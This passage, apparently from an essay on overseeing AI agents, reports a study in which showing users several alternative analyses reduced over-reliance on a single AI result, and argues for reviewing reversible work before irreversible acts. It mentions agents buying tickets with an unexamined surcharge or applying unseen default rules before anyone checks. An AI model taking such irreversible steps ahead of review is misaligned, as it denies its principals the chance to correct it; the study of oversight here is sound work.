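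An Agentic Path Map shows the user which other options the agent could have taken and what results they would have produced. To test the idea, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited 48 people with some training in statistics. Each considered two questions: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and what helps groups of capuchin monkeys win fights. For one question, the participant saw a single AI-generated analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result out of nine defensible analyses. For the other, they saw three or all nine results, with a grid showing which choices had produced each.

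The researchers measured over-reliance by how far people moved towards an extreme result:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (result shown − initial belief)

Somebody who starts at 10, sees a result of 50 and ends at 40 has moved three quarters of the way to the result, which is a weight of 0.75. Showing several analyses lowered the weight by 0.28 on average, with an uncertainty range of 0.15 to 0.41. The standardised effect was −0.63, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues class as very large. Participants also spent over two minutes longer on the display and found it more demanding. Nine analyses had no clear advantage over three.

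People rarely thought of alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative model or variable to adjust for. Another ten wanted to change one or the other but didn't suggest how. This is a serious problem for the usual review, in which the agent supplies a log of its actions and leaves the user to spot what it could have done differently.

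The experiment probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because a typical single analysis wouldn't be the most extreme of nine. It also measured beliefs about statistics, so it doesn't show that people would catch more broken norms. The alternatives came from a benchmark built by human experts, whereas an agent that draws its own map can include only the choices it notices, which is also the problem with asking. Running the agent several times and comparing the results, as LHAW does, would reveal some of the choices it missed, but not a bad default that every run shares.

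Review after the fact can't undo an irreversible act. If the teacher received the map after the agent had bought the tickets, they would learn the reason for the surcharge too late to avoid it. Alternatives are also harder to produce for irreversible acts, since an agent can price tickets both ways but can't sensibly buy both sets to compare the results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that the overhead of generating alternatives needs more study, particularly for irreversible tasks and purchases.

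The teacher would have needed to see the map after the price but before the purchase. A principal can often make time for a check like this by letting the agent do all the reversible work first. The migration agent could write to a copy of the database and list the rules it had applied to duplicates, deletion requests and free-text fields. Somebody could then check three rules, instead of 40 records, before the firm started using the new database. The agent can't take back an email once it has sent it to a customer, so it should leave the email as a draft until somebody has read it.
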